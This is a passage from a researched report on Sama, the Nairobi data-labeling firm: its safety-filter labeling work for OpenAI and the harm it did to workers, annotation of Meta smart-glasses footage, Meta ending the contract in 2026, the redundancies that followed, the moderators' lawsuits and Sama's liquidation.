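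Sama declined an on-camera interview. It told the program that about $2 an hour was a fair wage for the region and that "fully licensed professionals" had provided counseling. It also denied pushing workers to finish faster than projects required. The three former workers on the program called the counseling inadequate. They and nearly 200 others were suing Sama and Meta.

Later reports on Kenyan data workers mostly used Sama as background. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, passed its offices on the way from Nairobi airport and noted its contracts with Meta and OpenAI and the lawsuits over pay and trauma. His main subject was Michael Geoffrey Asia, an organizer who had annotated pornography and secretly posed as sex chatbots, jobs that Koebler did not link to Sama. A Rest of World report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre traced data from 39 African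 countries through subcontractors to clients such as OpenAI. It mentioned Sama because of the lawsuit over its work for Meta. Neither report compared Sama's old and new businesses.

Fairwork came closer to making such a comparison. In 2025, it described Sama as a supplier of data for generative AI and checked whether the company had kept the promises it made after the moderation scandal. It compared working conditions but did not assess whether the newer services made models safer.

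### Who bears the cost of safer models

The OpenAI labels had much the same purpose as Sama's later safety services, which was to stop a model from producing harmful text. They benefited ChatGPT's users and anyone its output might have hurt. The psychological harm fell on about three dozen people in Nairobi. Their labels also spared other people from reading similar text, because a filter trained on tens of thousands of passages can score millions more. The work would be easy to justify if all that mattered was how many people it helped and how many it harmed.

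Some of the workers had wanted to keep the job to support their families. Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think* concluded that nobody should have to look at such material daily, but that some people would rather do so than have no work. The article overstated the job losses, since most of the workers moved to other, lower-paid projects.

People can accept a job on bad terms because they have few alternatives. It is hard to say how few these workers had, since 60 Minutes put youth unemployment in Kenya as high as 67%, while Fairwork cited a World Bank estimate of 11.9%, presumably based on a different definition. Either way, the workers' wish to keep their income does not show that they thought the conditions were fair.

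Whether building a safer model justified the harm to workers depends largely on how much of that harm was avoidable. Descriptions of child abuse can disturb a reader however good the pay and counseling are. But the workers also complained of high quotas and rare, unhelpful counseling, and neither was necessary for making a filter. The need for a safer model can justify the labeling, but not the conditions the workers described. If the limits on exposure and the right to refuse tasks had worked as OpenAI described them, the company could have had a similar filter with less harm to the workers. Better conditions would have made the labels more expensive, but the contracts were worth only about $150,000, and by January 2023 OpenAI was reportedly discussing a valuation of $29 billion.

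Most of the newer work was probably much less disturbing. Correcting a shop's returns policy carries little risk of trauma, though red teaming might be traumatic. The complaints Fairwork published in 2025 were mainly about pay, targets, insecure contracts and fear of retaliation, not abusive content. Fairwork gave Sama a point for safe working conditions that year, after the company extended its illness and injury policy to mental health conditions caused by work.

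## The end of Meta's contract and Sama's liquidation, 2026

### The smart-glasses footage

At the start of 2026, almost three years after it stopped moderating Facebook, Sama was still labeling data for Meta. Part of the work was for Meta's smart glasses, which have a camera, a microphone and an AI assistant. Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026) describes the job as annotating video, images and speech. According to Digital Trends, Sama's staff also read transcripts of conversations with the Meta AI chatbot to check its answers for accuracy. This is model evaluation, so Meta was buying generative AI work from Sama as well as ordinary annotation.

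In late February, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, working with the Kenyan journalist Naipanoi Lepapa, published accounts from anonymous Sama annotators. Sama had left content moderation, but its annotators were still seeing explicit material. "We see everything, from living rooms to naked bodies," one said. According to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses*, the annotators had watched people having sex, using the toilet, undressing and handling bank details. HapaKenya (2026) also listed pornography and conversations about crime and violence.

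Fortune (2026) reported that the footage came from users who had opted into sharing data for AI training. One worker doubted that the users understood what this meant, saying "if they knew they wouldn't be recording". Users who did understand still could not consent for a partner or a stranger who walked into the frame.

Meta said that it filtered any content it shared with contractors, for example by blurring faces, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Cuts Off 1,000 Kenyan Contractors*. Even a filter that blurs every face can leave a naked body or a bank card visible, so Meta's statement doesn't contradict the workers' accounts.

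The Next Web reported that a class action lawsuit followed, along with investigations by regulators in the UK and Kenya and an advisory from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group. Meta paused its work with Sama while it looked into the concerns. The e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks dates the pause to March (*Sama, a Nairobi-based AI outsourcing firm, laid off more than 1,000*, 2026).

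### The redundancies of 16 April

On 16 April Sama announced that Meta had given formal notice to end a "major engagement at its Nairobi office", and that 1,108 people there would lose their jobs (AP, *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers*). Most of them worked on the canceled project. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* reports that Sama had tried and failed to change Meta's mind.

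Sama expected the layoffs to take effect before the end of the month. The newsletter Shopifreaks gave the notice period as six days, which would fit, but it was summarizing other reports and is weak evidence for so specific a figure. Sama said it was following the section of Kenya's Employment Act that governs redundancies, and it offered counseling and help with the transition. Annepeace Alwala, who ran Sama's operations in Kenya, said, "As is standard in our industry, client programmes evolve." The company said it would continue its core business of annotating data and evaluating models for its other clients.

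Sama had twice before cut jobs after giving up work, but at most about 200 at a time. It would have needed a very large new contract to absorb 1,108 people.

Vota (2026), in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, pointed out a related gap in the evidence from the randomized trial in Nairobi. Participants who had worked at Sama and then left still reported higher earnings at the end of the trial, which suggested that other employers valued the experience. But they had left one at a time, while Sama was hiring for a large contract. Nobody had measured what happens when more than a thousand people with the same skills start looking for work in one city in the same month.

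### Why Meta ended the contract

Meta told BBC News that it had dropped Sama "because they don't meet our standards", as quoted in SigmaLive's *Meta layoffs after smart glasses explicit footage claims*. Meta did not specify the standards in that statement. Sama replied that it had consistently met the operational, security and quality standards its clients required. "At no point were we notified of any failure to meet those standards," it said, according to NDTV. The two statements are hard to reconcile because a client that finds a serious breach usually tells the contractor before ending the contract. Either company could strengthen its case by publishing the correspondence.

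A Kenyan workers' organization alleged that Meta ended the contract because the annotators had spoken to journalists. Meta did not address the allegation in its reply to the BBC. Meta canceled the contract less than two months after the newspapers published the story, and it linked the pause to concerns the workers had raised. Both facts support the allegation, and the reports almost certainly set off the process that ended the contract.

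Meta's motive is less clear. It could have wanted to punish the workers for talking, to get away from an embarrassing story, to act on a real problem it found during the pause, or some combination of these. Technology companies commonly require contractors to keep data confidential, and Meta may have regarded the annotators' disclosures as a failure by Sama to meet its standards. If so, Meta and the workers' organization would be describing the same decision differently. This is speculation, but it would explain why Sama saw no failure, if it was thinking of the quality of its labels.

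Falling demand for human labeling is another possible explanation. WeeTracker's *How Losing One Client Suddenly Collapsed 1000+ Jobs In Kenya’s AI Hub* argued that large technology companies were relying less on human moderators and labelers as automated tools became cheaper and more capable. The companies offered shorter contracts and thinner margins for the work that still needed people.

Events elsewhere in the industry give this some support. Wheatley (2026), in *Amazon's Mechanical Turk service now on life support*, reported in July that Amazon's long-running marketplace for small online tasks had stopped accepting new users. In December, Sama's competitor Scale AI laid off dozens of people from the team that refines models for leading AI developers, but said it was still investing in that business (Faisal, 2026, *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*).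 Sama's own recent products had also been designed to reduce the human hours in each project.

A gradual decline in demand may explain why Meta was able to leave Sama, but it doesn't explain why Meta paused the work within weeks of the newspaper reports. In April, Tech-ish asked whether the work would go to software, another supplier or another country. If Meta hired another contractor to do the same labeling, it still needed the work, and falling demand had little to do with its decision.

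### The moderators' lawsuits

Sama also faced claims from its old moderation business. Daniel Motaung, who had led an attempt to unionize its Facebook moderators in 2019, sued Sama and Meta in 2022. Sama says it fired Motaung for bullying and coercing colleagues. In 2023 more than 180 other moderators sued both companies and Majorel, the contractor that took over the moderation. They said they had lost their jobs at Sama for organizing a union and Majorel had then blacklisted them. Settlement talks collapsed that October (Obulutsa, Ross and Potter, 2023, *Mediation fails between Meta and Kenyan moderators, rights group says*). In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected Meta's attempt to stop the two cases, so both could go to trial in Kenya, according to the legal blog Conflict of Laws. The moderators who sued in 2023 were seeking $1.6 billion, or nearly $9 million each, and AP described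 their case as ongoing when it reported the layoffs. Another 30 former moderators have filed a separate suit against Meta and Sama's Kenyan company for 3.6 billion shillings, or roughly $28 million (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*).

### The letter to creditors

On 9 November, less than seven months after the redundancy notices, TIME published *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026), an exclusive report on a letter Sama had sent to its creditors. According to the report, the company was winding down its operations and liquidating its assets. Sama had therefore abandoned its April plan to continue annotation and model evaluation. A company in liquidation can sell its software or contracts, so parts of the generative AI business could in principle continue under another owner.

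Sama's explanation that the lawsuits were to blame is plausible but probably incomplete. Even a small part of the $1.6 billion the moderators sought could far exceed what Sama earned from moderation, since its contract with Meta for that work was worth $3.9 million in 2022. Defending the cases also cost money, and unresolved claims can put off lenders, buyers and new clients.

According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, Kenyan tech workers who went to court to block a bill said that the country's president had promised in December 2024 to change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits.

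Sama had already operated under the lawsuits for four years. The obvious change in 2026 was the loss of Meta's business, which left the company with less income to pay for its defense. Sama also had a reason to emphasize the lawsuits, because creditors may be more forgiving of a company brought down by litigation than of one that relied too much on a single client. Most likely, Sama could have survived the loss of Meta without the lawsuits, or withstood the lawsuits for longer with Meta's money, but could not survive both at once.

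The liquidation makes it harder for the moderators to collect from Sama if they win, because the proceeds from a liquidated company's assets go toward its debts, and little may be left for people whose claims are still in court. The effect depends largely on which company is being liquidated. The 30 moderators are suing Sama's Kenyan company, Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited. Liquidating Sama's American company, Samasource Impact Sourcing Inc, would not automatically dissolve the Kenyan one, though a Kenyan company that depended on American contracts might not have much to pay with.

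The 2024 appeal ruling therefore became more valuable to the moderators, because it let them continue their case against Meta, which could pay, though it did not establish that Meta owed them anything. Eight days after TIME's article, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reported that The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan group that campaigns on technology companies' conduct in Africa, wanted compensation for data workers, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing. The group argued that the current system leaves workers pursuing a contractor while the client benefits from their work.

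### Sama's dependence on Meta

The 1,108 redundancies equaled about a third of the roughly 3,300 Sama workers Fairwork counted in East Africa in 2025. This is only a rough measure of Sama's dependence on Meta, since some of the people who lost their jobs did other work and some people on the Meta contract may have stayed. *BPO giant Samasource to cut over 1,000 jobs after Meta ends contract* (Nzomo, 2026) called the Meta work central to Sama's operations in Kenya. Sama did not disclose the contract's value, so the contract's share of Sama's revenue could have been well above or below a third.

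Sama already depended on Meta in early 2023, when about 1,500 people at Sama were labeling data for Meta, roughly half of the "over 3,000" staff that Gonzalez mentioned that October. During the years it sold generative AI services, Sama became somewhat less reliant on Meta, if these figures are comparable with those for 2026, but it still could not lose the contract safely.

It is difficult to estimate how much of Sama's remaining business was generative AI, partly because some staff on the Meta contract had been checking a chatbot's answers. When Meta left, Sama therefore lost generative AI work as well as video labeling.

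The liquidation suggests that the newer services had not grown large enough to replace the Meta contract. If they had, Sama could probably have continued as a smaller company, as it planned to in April. This inference is uncertain, however, because a large enough legal claim can ruin an otherwise profitable business.

Sama's ethical reputation was not enough to keep its largest projects. Vota recalls a 2017 discussion in New York at which the company, then called Samasource, said that donors had heavily subsidized it for eight years. Researchers at the same event reported that clients had called the social benefits of this kind of outsourcing "the cherry on top".
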